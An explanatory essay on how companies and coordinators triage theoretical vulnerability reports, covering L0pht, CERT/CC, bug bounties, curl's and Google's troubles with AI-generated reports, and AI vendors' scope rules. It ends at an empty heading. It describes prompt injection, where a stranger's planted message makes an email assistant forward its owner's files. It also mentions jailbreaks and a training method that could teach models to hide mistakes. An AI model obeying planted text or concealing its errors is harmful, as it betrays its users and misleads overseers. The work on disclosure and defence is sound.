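# Theoretical Reports of AI Vulnerabilities: How Institutions Receive Them and Act on Them

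## What a theoretical vulnerability report is and what happens to it

In a theoretical vulnerability report, somebody argues or calculates that a system can fail but does not demonstrate the failure on the system in use. Software companies have received such reports for decades, and AI companies and regulators now receive them too. The best-known reply to one is "That vulnerability is completely theoretical," which L0pht, a group of hackers in Boston, put on its website in the 1990s and attributed to Microsoft. The group placed its slogan, "Making the theoretical practical since 1992," beneath the quotation.

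The attribution rests on L0pht's word. Jericho's *That Vulnerability is "Theoretical"!* gathers the memories of several members and an archived copy of the web page, but nobody produced a Microsoft document containing the sentence. The members also disagree about which flaw it concerned. Weld Pond (the members used hacker names) recalled a spokesperson's remark about one of Microsoft's remote-login protocols. Space Rogue thought it was about the way Windows NT handled passwords, and Mudge recalled a magazine article that called the group's password-cracking program a theoretical risk. The dates are also hard to reconcile, because Weld Pond put the slogan at about 1995 and the password cracker came out in 1997.

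The closest recorded statement from a named Microsoft employee is milder. In April 1997 L0pht announced that the next version of its password cracker, L0phtCrack, would work without an administrator's password. Mike Nash, a marketing director for Windows NT Server, told Lange (1997), in *Hackers keep the heat on Windows NT security*, that this was "a pretty significant claim that's unsubstantiated." His objection was fair, since L0pht had run the program only in a test environment and had not released it.

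Three months later Mudge posted the details to a security mailing list. A Windows magazine had written that breaking the passwords would take some 5,000 years. L0pht (1997) answered that Windows cut a 14-character password into two halves of seven and scrambled each half separately, so an attacker could guess the halves one at a time. With 36 possible characters (letters and digits), a 14-character password has 36^14 possible values, about 6 × 10^21, while each half has only 36^7, about 8 × 10^10. Mudge had already told Lange that trying every possibility took three days on an ordinary PC.

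The famous sentence is therefore doubtful as a quotation, but other people have described the same habit. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier recalled that companies called a flaw "theoretical" until a hacker wrote a program that used it, and that the companies then patched it quickly. L0pht's members told Timberg (2015) that their messages to Microsoft's security address seemed to disappear. All of these accounts come from the companies' critics.

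### Terms and levels of evidence

The terms for problems in AI systems are not yet settled. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 12 systems for reporting these problems and designs a common form. Its broadest term is flaw, which means any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a safety or security policy to be violated, whether or not anyone intends harm. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use. For example, a model has a vulnerability if some input, called a jailbreak, makes it produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A hazard is a set of conditions that could lead to harm but has not yet done so, and it does not require an attacker. A medical chatbot that confuses milligrams with micrograms is a hazard before any patient takes a wrong dose. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has happened.

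Longpre and colleagues define "hazard" and "vulnerability" in nearly the same words, and note that safety engineers use the first term and security professionals the second. Their form sorts cases by whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it.

A proof of concept is a working demonstration that a vulnerability can be exploited, and it need not do damage. For a flaw in Internet Explorer 4, L0pht made a web page that only locked up the visitor's processor. This showed that a stranger could run instructions on the machine. According to Weld Pond in *'Microsoft Was Freaking Out'* (Fisher, 2018), Microsoft then offered to fix such flaws if the group would tell it before publishing. This arrangement is now standard and is called coordinated disclosure.

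Most reports fall somewhere between a bare argument and a working attack. For example, suppose a company sells an assistant that can read a customer's email, send replies, and forward files.

1. Argument. A researcher writes to the company that the assistant takes in strangers' messages and its owner's commands as one stream of text. A stranger could therefore plant a command in a message and have the assistant forward the owner's mail. (The name for this is prompt injection: text from an untrusted source that an AI system follows as if it were its user's instruction.)
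2. Calculation or proof. The company has published a test in which the assistant obeyed one planted command in 1,000. The researcher calculates that, if each attempt succeeds or fails independently, an attacker who sends 1,000 messages has a chance of 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%, of succeeding at least once. With 3,000 messages the chance is 95%.
3. Demonstration on a test system. The researcher builds a similar assistant from a freely available model, and a planted command makes it forward a file.
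4. Reproduction on the system in use. The researcher opens two accounts with the company and gets the same result from the real product.
5. Attack or accident. Somebody steals a customer's mail this way.

A report stays theoretical through level 3 because nobody has yet shown the failure on the product itself. The levels measure how close the evidence is to the system in use, not how certain the failure is. A correct proof can leave less doubt than a demonstration on a test system that differs from the product in an important way. L0pht's password arithmetic, for example, was level 2, but it was already decisive for anyone who knew how Windows stored passwords.

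MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, uses a shorter scale in ATLAS, its catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) calls a technique "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it worked in a red-team exercise (an authorised mock attack) or on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. These labels correspond roughly to levels 3, 4 and 5. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that lets defenders rank threats by maturity. The scale has no label for a technique supported only by argument or calculation. That limit is sensible for a catalogue of attacks, but a security team that plans only from the filter will not see such threats.

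### From submission to publication

Most companies follow roughly the same steps when they handle a report. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports between researchers and vendors since 1988, sets out these steps in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, adapted from an international standard. The newest official advice is *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with the National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain.

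The reporter first submits the report by email or web form. CISA advises companies to separate this channel from customer support, where staff may overlook or undervalue a report, and to respond within a set time, such as two or three business days. It also wants each company to publish the minimum contents of a report, and gives as examples a summary of the vulnerability "or" a proof of concept. Taken literally, the "or" means that a written argument could be enough. CISA's ideal report, however, includes a pared-down proof of concept, a write-up, and an assessment of the impact.

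Next the company checks whether the report is in scope, using its published list of what it will and will not consider. CERT/CC's *Report Validation* puts this check before the credibility check, which is unnecessary if the report would be out of scope even if true. CERT/CC suggests passing such a report to someone better placed to handle it instead of dropping it. Some reports at levels 1 and 2 end here, especially in bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for valid reports and may exclude theoretical ones by rule.

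Next, an analyst tries to reproduce the problem, and a report at level 1 or 2 usually stops here. CERT/CC treats a report as credible once the vendor or an independent analyst has confirmed the flaw. Otherwise, the analyst weighs signs for and against its credibility. The researcher who argued that the email assistant would obey strangers can strengthen the report by naming the product, describing the attack and suggesting a remedy. But the argument includes no working message, and CERT/CC counts a lack of detail for reproduction against a report, as it does extraordinary claims without extraordinary evidence. The calculation is also hard to confirm. An analyst can check the arithmetic in a minute, but the result depends on the rate of one in 1,000 and on the attempts being independent, and testing either assumption takes thousands of messages.

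CERT/CC's advice does not require the analyst to close the case. Under that advice, the analyst should start by presuming that a report is credible. If reproduction is too difficult, the analyst may consider the reporter's reputation and the harm that would follow if the claim were true. The case can stay open while the reporter answers questions. If the analyst declines it, CERT/CC recommends giving reasons and a chance to appeal. A company that did all this would keep some theoretical reports under consideration, but it would spend more staff time on them.

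If the company accepts a report as valid, it gives the flaw a severity rating, which determines how soon anyone works on it. CISA warns companies not to assume, when they rate a flaw, that customers have already applied the recommended protections. A manager then assigns the case to the engineers responsible for the affected part, which is harder when the report is about a whole design than when it describes a bug in one component. The email assistant's flaw comes from how the language model, the mail software and the permission settings interact, so three teams could each reasonably say that it belongs to another. The engineers write a fix or add some other protection, or the company refuses to do either. After a fix, the company publishes an advisory and a record in CVE, the public register that gives each known vulnerability a number, and customers install the update.

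### False dismissals and false alarms

Triage means deciding which reports to examine, in what order and with how much effort. It can go wrong through a false dismissal, where the institution closes a report that describes a real flaw, or a false alarm, where it spends effort on a report that describes no real flaw.

An invented example shows the trade-off between false alarms and false dismissals. A team has 100 hours a week, and a full examination takes five. Each week it receives 20 reports with a proof of concept, of which 12 describe real flaws, and 80 reports without one, of which four do. If the team examines only the reports with a proof of concept, it uses all its hours, finds 12 flaws, and makes eight false alarms and four false dismissals. Catching those four as well would take another 400 hours, 380 of them spent on false alarms. Without the extra hours, each theoretical report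 the team examines takes the place of a demonstrated one, which is 12 times as likely to be real (60% against 5%).

These figures seem to favor demanding proof, assuming that reports with and without proof take equally long to check and that the real flaws among them are equally harmful. The team should examine the theoretical reports first if their real flaws are on average more than 12 times as harmful as those in reports with proof, or if a quick check could settle a theoretical report in under 25 minutes, a twelfth of the usual time. In practice, much depends on whether anyone can devise such checks.

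CERT/CC says it would rather do a bit of extra work on a bad report than reject a legitimate one. But false alarms can lead analysts to dismiss legitimate reports later. CERT/CC also warns that a heavy load of reports tires analysts, who then do poorer work and may miss an important one.

A false alarm wastes the company's staff time, but a false dismissal mostly harms users, which is why Schneier calls vulnerabilities "largely an externality" for the company that sells the software. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore dismiss more reports than its users would want. The computer scientist Dan Wallach also told Timberg that people spend money on real problems and not on hypothetical ones.

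### Why AI systems make triage harder

Ordinary software usually does the same thing each time it gets the same input. A language model typically picks its words partly at random, so the same message may work once and then fail many times. If the email assistant obeys one planted command in 1,000, an analyst who sends ten test messages has a 99% chance of missing the failure. The analyst would have to send about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Failing to reproduce the problem in a few tests, which is fair evidence against an ordinary bug report, is therefore nearly no evidence against a report like this.

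The analyst may also test a different system from the one the reporter used. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it (website, programming interface or another company's product) and the reporter's location. Most of the reporting systems in the survey ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

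Flaws in trained models are also hard to repair. When Mudge published an attack on the mail program Sendmail, he could name the faulty function and the file that contained it. Few flaws in a trained model can be located this way, because the behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together. The usual assumption that a flaw has a vendor who can fix it may also fail. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes an early case. CERT/CC had issued a notice that every classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent is open to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the program misjudges them. Gradient descent is the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. CERT/CC then asked whom it should contact, but the inventors of the method had not deployed it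 in any product, and nobody had a list of the products that used it.

Even when the developers are easy to identify, one flaw may affect many of them. Some jailbreaks, for example, work on models from several companies. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, so a researcher who wants every affected company to know must write to each. The companies' reporting forms range from seven to 53 fields. Reporting to each company also gives a theoretical report more chances to be dismissed, since any of them can close it for lacking a demonstration on its own model.

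Some reports concern systems that nobody has built yet. A researcher may argue that a planned training method will teach models to hide their mistakes, or that an assistant with access to bank accounts will be unsafe with any filter now available. These reports have no product that could be in scope and no version number to enter in the form. Tests on a smaller model or a mock-up can bring the evidence to level 3, but it can't go higher until the company builds the system. By then the fix may take far more work. Timberg found that Microsoft, once it took security seriously, needed years to add protections to software designed without them.

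## Why bug bounties demand a working demonstration

A report to a bug bounty programme takes almost no effort to send, but checking it takes skilled people's time. The project behind curl, a free program that moves data over the internet, paid for vulnerability reports from 2019 until January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), blamed the large number of false reports for the decision to stop. He had estimated the previous summer that three or four members of his security team each spent 30 minutes to three hours on every report. Some had only about three hours a week for curl. Companies with paid staff have the same problem. The search software company Elastic wrote in *Agents vs. agents* (2026) that a senior engineer there spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report.

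The reporter also knows more than the company about how good the report is. Reporters know whether they ran the attack or only imagined it, and whether they read the code or pasted in a scanner's output. Someone who has found a real flaw can often build a working proof of concept with some extra effort, while someone who has found nothing can't. Economists call this kind of evidence a signal, meaning that it is easier to produce for people who have something real to offer. The proof of concept also saves the company work, since its engineers need a way to trigger the flaw when they test their fix.

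A demonstration is hard to fake only if the company runs it. In May 2025, curl received a report of an attack on its code for HTTP/3, a recent web protocol. Brockmeier (2026) recounts in *Open source security in spite of AI* that the report included a proof of concept and output from a debugger, a tool for watching a program as it runs. The debugger output was fake, and the function the reporter blamed did not exist in curl. Stenberg admitted he had wasted far too much time on the report.

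### Why reporters don't check their own findings

Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, built a mathematical model of the problem. In the model, hackers spend t hours looking for flaws and v hours checking what they have found. They make D(t) discoveries, of which a fraction Φ are real vulnerabilities. They throw away the discoveries they have found to be false and report all the others. Each real one earns a bounty b, and each hour costs them W, the value of whatever else they could have done with it. Their payoff is therefore

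b · Φ · D(t) − W · (t + v).

Checking a discovery takes the hacker time v and brings no benefit, so the hacker's best choice is v = 0. A real discovery earns the bounty whether or not the hacker checked it, and a false one carries no penalty for the hacker, though the company pays to process both.

Laszka and colleagues then compared three remedies in a numerical example where one discovery in five is real and a valid report is worth ten times the cost of processing any report. The table shows how much each remedy improves the company's net benefit compared with no remedy, first when all hackers are equally good at checking their discoveries and then when half the types of hacker are worse at it.

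| Remedy | Equal skill | Mixed skill |
|---|---|---|
| Accept reports only from hackers with a high enough share of valid ones | 70% | 31% |
| Limit how many reports each hacker may send | 55% | 13% |
| Raise bounties but deduct money for each invalid report | 69% | 52% |

The best accuracy threshold for equally skilled hackers was 74%. By the model's equations, a hacker with 100 discoveries would have to check about 91 of them to meet it, and would send 27 reports, 20 of them real. Without the threshold, the same hacker would send all 100. Deductions do better when skills are mixed because each hacker can check as much as is worthwhile for them, whereas under a single threshold everyone must meet the same standard.

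The percentages depend on formulas that the researchers chose, so they are better for ranking the remedies than for predicting their effects. The model also assumes that the company recognises every valid report it processes, and it leaves out users' losses. It therefore explains why companies want reporters to do the checking, but it can't measure what companies lose when a correct report is too hard to check.

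HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, already offered accuracy thresholds and limits on the number of reports. According to HackerOne figures cited by Laszka and colleagues, the share of invalid submissions fell from 54% to about 25% after it introduced such measures.

Companies put up with the invalid reports because bounties have been a cheap way to find flaws. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of payments for flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties for Chrome, or about $1,160 each, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for Firefox, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vulnerability Rewards Programs Pay Greater Economic Rewards than Hiring Full-Time Researchers* (2013). The study concluded that bounties were at least twice as cost-effective as hiring security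 researchers, and SecurityWeek gave the upper end of its range as hundreds of times. But the payment totals leave out the hours that engineers spent on reports that earned nothing. Sridhar and Ng (2021) later found support for the cost-effectiveness of bounties in a large set of data from HackerOne, where Ng worked.

### The HackerOne and GitHub rules

HackerOne gives its customers *Standard Ineligible Findings*, a ready-made list of findings that they will not normally accept. The list includes two kinds of "theoretical vulnerabilities." One kind requires "unlikely user interaction or circumstances," such as physical access to the victim's device. The other kind, such as a web page that reveals which version of a program the server runs, does not "demonstrate real-world security impact." Analysts close these reports as invalid "except in rare circumstances demonstrating clear security impact."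 A customer that worries about something on the list, such as attackers with physical access, can say so on its own policy page.

"Theoretical" means something different here than in the previous section. A researcher can prove that a server reveals its version number, and HackerOne will still call the vulnerability theoretical because nobody has shown that it matters. HackerOne's list is mostly about harm, while evidence levels are about whether the failure occurs. A report at level 1 or 2 usually demonstrates neither the failure nor the harm.

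GitHub, which hosts software projects, tightened its bug bounty rules in 2026 and now requires "a working proof of concept with demonstrated security impact." A report is incomplete if it claims that something "could lead to" harm without showing that it does. Reporters may use AI if they verify the results. Reports in a category that GitHub has excluded may lower the sender's reputation score on HackerOne. If a report leads to a fix but shows no significant security impact, the reporter gets GitHub merchandise instead of money.

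Even a working demonstration may not be enough. GitHub generally excludes prompt injection through content that the user chose to give an AI tool, because it regards the decision to trust that content as the user's responsibility. (AI companies set their own limits on such reports.)

### curl from 2019 to 2026

curl's bounty began well. In its first five and a half years the team received 477 reports and confirmed 73 of them, or 15.4%, as vulnerabilities. Another 92 described ordinary bugs and 311 described no bug at all. Stenberg wrote then that the bad reports were usually not a problem, because the worst ones took only a few minutes to dismiss. He was more worried about long, well-argued reports that turned out to be wrong.

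In 2025 curl received many more such reports because people were asking chatbots to find flaws and sending in the answers. The share of reports that the team could confirm fell below 5%. Brockmeier reports that before ending the bounty, the project used a form to ask reporters whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, until people stopped admitting it. The project also tried bans, but a banned user could open a new account the next day.

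curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April the share of confirmed reports was back to 15 or 16%, and the volume was about double that of 2025. Almost every reporter now used AI, but the reports were mostly very good. The latest detailed figures come from November, when Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that uses AI to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, sent curl 45 findings in one email, of which the team confirmed five.

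The last column below assumes that each report takes three hours of work in total.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed | Hours per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | 477 | 15.4% | about 20 |
| 2025 | about two a week | under 5% | more than 60 |
| April 2026 | about double the 2025 rate | 15–16% | about 20 |
| November 2026 (OSS-Scanner) | 45 | 11.1% | 27 |

Three hours is a rough figure. Stenberg estimated that three or four people each spend 30 minutes to three hours, which adds up to between 1.5 and 12 hours.

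The curl team's workload grew even as the reports improved, because more of them arrived. At two reports a week and a 5% confirmation rate, the team would spend six hours a week on reports and find one flaw every ten weeks. By May, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026), curl was receiving more than one report a day. At seven reports a week and a 15% confirmation rate, the team would spend 21 hours a week and find about one flaw each week. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. The maintainers were so tired that they refused all vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with paid support. According to Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments*, they have asked people since 26 October to report less serious flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess them.

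The end of the rewards probably explains only part of the recovery in quality. Submissions dropped in February but came back in March, when there was still no money offered. In an informal poll, people from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. Better AI tools are the more likely cause. Money can't fully explain the bad reports of 2025 either, because HackerOne's figures showed no comparable rise at other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails.

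### Google's pause

Google asked for better proof before it closed part of its bug bounty programme. In March 2026 the team behind its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go, complained of AI-generated reports with invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw. Other reports described real errors in code that never runs, as Keverenge (2026) notes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. Google stopped paying for some less important flaws and began to demand "higher-quality proof" for certain reports. One acceptable form of proof was to reproduce the flaw with OSS-Fuzz, a service that feeds programs huge numbers of odd inputs to make them fail, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026).

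This was not enough, and on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in the products themselves because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid." Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, adds that some flaws affecting Google Cloud may still qualify under another programme, and that Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that the Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid for curl's rewards, also paused new reports in 2026.

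Requiring proof lets analysts close bad reports sooner, but it doesn't stop people from sending them. Someone still has to open each report and check whether the proof is missing or fake. Google's pause also excludes people with a working demonstration from that programme.

### Automated triage

HackerOne has kept its programmes open by automating much of the initial review of reports. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that the third quarter of 2026 was HackerOne's busiest ever, with 130% more submissions than a year earlier. AI agents now handle nearly half of all reports and close the clear cases, such as spam and duplicates. If the researcher comments on an automatic closure, a person reviews it. HackerOne also requires people to verify their identity before they submit to a bounty programme, which makes it harder to replace a banned account.

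Elastic, which received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, runs its own AI agent on those that pass HackerOne's filter. Before running any code, the agent reads the report and assesses who could realistically carry out the attack and whether that person already has the same access legitimately. A second AI reviewer scores the severity independently, then challenges the analysis. The system can recommend reproducing the flaw, rejecting the report, asking for more information, or accepting the flaw as theoretical. If it recommends reproduction, it follows the researcher's steps on an isolated machine that shuts down after 30 minutes. About half of these attempts confirm the flaw. A human makes the final decision. Processing a typical report costs about $2.

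At that price a company can afford to have every written argument read carefully, even without a demonstration, which weakens the economic case for rejecting theoretical reports unread. But the accuracy figures are less reassuring for such reports. Elastic's agent agreed with its human engineers on 85% of 764 old reports. Since the agent rejects about 70% of what it reads, much of that agreement may come from easy rejections, and the 85% figure does not show how many valid reports the agent would reject.

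Elastic also measures the agent against its engineers' past decisions and tells it to expect more evidence for types of flaw they have rarely accepted. If the engineers wrongly dismissed a kind of theoretical report for years, the agent will learn to do the same. Elastic could test for this by giving the agent old reports that the engineers rejected but that later turned out to be right.

### Flaws that nobody can safely demonstrate

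Requiring a demonstration works well for an ordinary bug in a program that the researcher can install at home, but badly when the researcher can't run the test. For example, a researcher might calculate that a hospital's drug pumps will all stop if a server sends them a certain message. The researcher could buy one pump and test it, but could not responsibly stop the pumps in a working hospital. Other tests would mean breaking into a third party's computers, which is usually illegal, and the company that receives the report can't give permission on the third party's behalf. Some tests also require calculations that need more computing power than any outsider can buy.

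Some AI failures are also rare, which makes them hard to demonstrate. A researcher might need thousands of messages to make the email assistant in the previous section fail once, and an analyst who then repeated the successful message would probably not see the failure. The researcher could send a log of all the attempts, but logs are easy to fake.

One defence of the rule is that attackers have to make their attacks work too. If a flaw is too expensive for a researcher to demonstrate, most criminals will also find it too expensive to use, though a government may have a much larger budget. This defence fails when a demonstration would be dangerous or illegal, because attackers are willing to cause damage and break the law, so the rule holds back only the researchers who would have reported the flaw.

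### When AI makes demonstrations cheap

A proof of concept used to show both that the failure occurs and that a competent person had put effort into the report. AI tools can now produce proofs of concept in bulk, so including one is weaker evidence of effort. It is still as good a test of whether the failure occurs, because the analyst can run it and see the program crash.

Tools that make demonstrations easier to produce can therefore help honest reporters meet the rule. XBOW, an AI tool that attacks websites to test them, reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking after reporting 285 vulnerabilities. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW credited fixed, non-AI checks of each finding, according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. Across HackerOne's platform, submissions rose 76% in the year to March 2026, while the share confirmed as exploitable stayed at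 about 25% (HackerOne, 2026). That share should have fallen if the tools had produced only reports that couldn't be confirmed.

A working demonstration is better at showing that a failure is real than that it matters. The 45 findings that Anthropic's scanner sent to curl came with reproducers, code that triggers the problem. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team judged 36 of them to be real bugs but not vulnerabilities. Three were not bugs, and one proposed a fix that would have created the flaw it warned about. curl had recently raised its standard for the lowest severity, which accounts for some of the rejections. Still, Stenberg called many of the problems "more theoretical" because no user had ever run into them.

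Another dispute concerned host names that begin with a dot. curl wrongly accepted a security certificate for such a name, and the team fixed the mistake. But the internet's naming system doesn't allow these names, so an attacker would need an unlikely series of other conditions to exploit the bug. When curl refused to issue an entry in the CVE register, the reporter appealed to MITRE, which sided with curl in June 2026. Stenberg argues that curl should not issue an entry for a harmless bug, because every entry makes security teams around the world assess and install an update. By that reasoning, a false alarm can also create work for users once a company publishes it.

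A good demonstration can still help a team respond much faster. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the same scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in years, one that might let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Tong's report included a complete environment for reproducing the attack. Curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours and moved its next release two weeks earlier.

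### Deposits, reputation and payment for analysis

A company could charge a deposit and return it if the report turns out to be valid. If the bounty is $500, someone whose reports have a 1% chance of being valid can expect $5 from each, so a $6 deposit would make them lose money on average. A careful reporter who is right half the time would still expect to gain $247 per report. Stuart Schechter proposed in 2002 that testers should pay the cost of processing their reports, but Laszka and colleagues object that this would keep many hackers away. Stenberg also rejected a fee for curl. He wrote that international payments and refunds would create more work, and that some people with real findings would not pay. Deposits pose a further problem for theoretical reports, because the company decides whether an argument is valid and keeps the money if it rejects the argument.

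Reputation scores cost the reporter nothing up front, and identity checks make a bad score harder to escape. But most people who report to curl have never reported to it before, and an expert with one important warning may have no score. Strict scoring also discourages established reporters from sending anything they can't confirm. In Laszka and colleagues' example, hackers held to 74% accuracy could leave only about nine of every 100 discoveries unchecked, and they would have little reason to include a theoretical flaw among those nine.

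A company could pay for a sound argument even without a demonstration. GitHub gives merchandise for reports that lead to a fix, and Google pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. Both are small steps in this direction, but neither rewards the argument itself. A company that did would attract long, plausible reports written by AI, which take the longest to refute. It could reduce this problem by paying only for a short argument with a specific prediction that its own engineers can test, such as "this message will stop the pump on your test bench." The engineers would run the dangerous or expensive part of the demonstration themselves, and the company would pay the reporter if the prediction came true.

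## How AI companies decide which reports count

An AI company must decide whether a report describes a kind of problem it handles before it weighs the evidence. This is often easy with ordinary software, since nearly everyone agrees that a stranger should not be able to read a customer's files. AI products can also invent facts, give dangerous advice or follow instructions hidden in a web page, and companies disagree about which of these failures are vulnerabilities. A company can therefore reject a report that includes a working demonstration on the grounds that the problem isn't a vulnerability.

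### The policies of 264 vendors

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the reporting rules of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They found the companies in lists of AI products that Gartner, a market research firm, publishes for corporate buyers. For each company, they searched the main bug bounty platforms, the company's own website, and security.txt files, where website owners give a contact for security reports. They noted which AI flaws each policy accepted or excluded, and used archived copies to trace how the policies changed.

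The researchers found no way, not even an email address, to report a flaw to 96 of the companies (36%). Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies, though 48% of the companies that provide the underlying models did. The table shows how many times the policies put some common types of flaw in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
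| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (tampering with what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small enough that if one more company accepted jailbreaks, the share in scope would rise from 27% to 36%. Still, the pattern is clear enough. Companies agree about flaws that break an ordinary security rule, and nearly all accept reports of model extraction, which threatens their own property. They disagree most about reports on the text that a model produces.

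Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to the AI vendors they studied, but only 5% of those vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news stories, which cover offensive or false output more than quiet data theft, so the 41% figure may overstate how much of the harm these problems cause.

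Policies have changed quickly, with most of the changes coming after 2022. The earliest AI rule in the study was an exclusion that the travel site Tripadvisor added in December 2018. Of 33 bounty programmes that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less. Policies that mention AI are more likely to include a promise to reply within a set time (65% against 31%) and some protection for researchers from legal action (67% against 18%). The companies that wrote them may simply have better-developed security programmes.

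Piao and colleagues divide the vendors into three groups. The 46 "proactive" vendors tell researchers how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports and explain what they exclude. Another 29 mostly give lists, and eight send AI issues to a separate channel that pays nothing. The 115 "silent" vendors have a policy or a contact for security reports but don't mention AI there. Of the 103 "restrictive" vendors, only seven refuse AI reports outright, and the other 96 have no reporting channel.

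A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, has such a policy but has fixed a prompt injection flaw. The study covers what companies publish, not how they handle reports, so it can't show how often each group closes a correct one. But it suggests that theoretical reports get little help even from the nine companies that encourage AI reports, because a report with only an argument doesn't qualify for the exceptions they make to their exclusions. Five make exceptions for demonstrable harm, and four for flaws that are reproducible or come with a strong proof of concept.

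### Finding the right form

A researcher also has to work out where to send the report. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and identified five problems. Many AI researchers didn't know that the forms existed, or couldn't tell whether they could stay anonymous, which only three of the 12 systems allow. The systems defined their scopes ambiguously and used incompatible categories. The forms also left out details that engineers need, and reports rarely reached other affected companies. For example, only two of the forms ask whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, although companies said this affects which flaws they handle first.

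The fifth problem is that some evidence is itself illegal. If an image model can produce child sexual abuse material, a researcher who saves an example as proof may be committing a crime, whatever the motive. Few of the forms include instructions for this case. A written argument may be the only report a researcher can lawfully send about such a flaw, so a company that insists on a demonstration may be asking the researcher to break the law.

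FLARE-AI, the form that Longpre and colleagues built, accepts every kind of flaw and begins with three yes-or-no questions. Two are the questions mentioned earlier, about existing harm and bad intent, and the third is whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the third stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which questions come next. An email assistant that might obey a stranger's message has harmed nobody yet but could serve an attacker, so the form treats the flaw as a vulnerability and asks about attackers. For a hazard such as the medical chatbot that confuses doses, the reporter skips those questions. Only six fields are required, and the reporter can send the report to several companies and agencies at once.

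A warning that the chatbot will confuse doses has no obvious place on the AI companies' own forms. In the survey, the forms at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI covered vulnerabilities or safety incidents, and only outside organisations such as the AI Incident Database accepted hazards. The warning describes neither a vulnerability nor an incident until a patient takes the wrong dose. FLARE-AI can deliver the warning to the developer, but the developer still decides whether it is in scope. The three opening questions also don't cover how strong the evidence is, so an argument alone goes into the same category as a working attack.

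### The scope at four companies

The most recent rules are from OpenAI (2026), which announced a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 for problems that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities. The programme covers attacks in which planted text takes over a user's agent, an AI system that acts for the user, for example by browsing the web or sending email. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's own secrets and ways around its account controls. Piao and colleagues had earlier counted OpenAI among the companies that sent AI issues to a channel without rewards, so the programme expanded what OpenAI rewards.

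OpenAI's bounty program still excludes jailbreaks, such as those that make a model use rude language or return information anyone could find with a search engine. The company occasionally runs private bounties for some more dangerous subjects, such as biological risks.

Two of OpenAI's provisions leave a little room for reports without a full demonstration. A report of an agent taking a harmful action that OpenAI hasn't listed must "indicate plausible and material harm." OpenAI may also reward an unlisted flaw if it offers a direct path to user harm and OpenAI could take specific steps to fix it. Neither provision mentions a proof of concept, though an analyst could still ask for one.

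According to Piao and colleagues, in August 2025 Google had a separate programme for abuse of its products. It did not reward reports of jailbreaks but accepted reports of ways to steal a model's architecture or weights. Longpre and colleagues checked Google's form in January 2026 and found that Google sorted prompt attacks into four categories, accepted reports in three, and directed reports of harmful content to other channels.

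Microsoft had its own severity table for AI flaws and revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the study. Microsoft described one kind of flaw as an input that produces "a deterministic, but highly unexpected output," which seems to exclude inputs that cause a failure only some of the time. In its policy, Anthropic invited reports on any safety concern about its AI model, Claude, but its bounty for model safety was open only to invited researchers.

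### OpenAI's 50% rule

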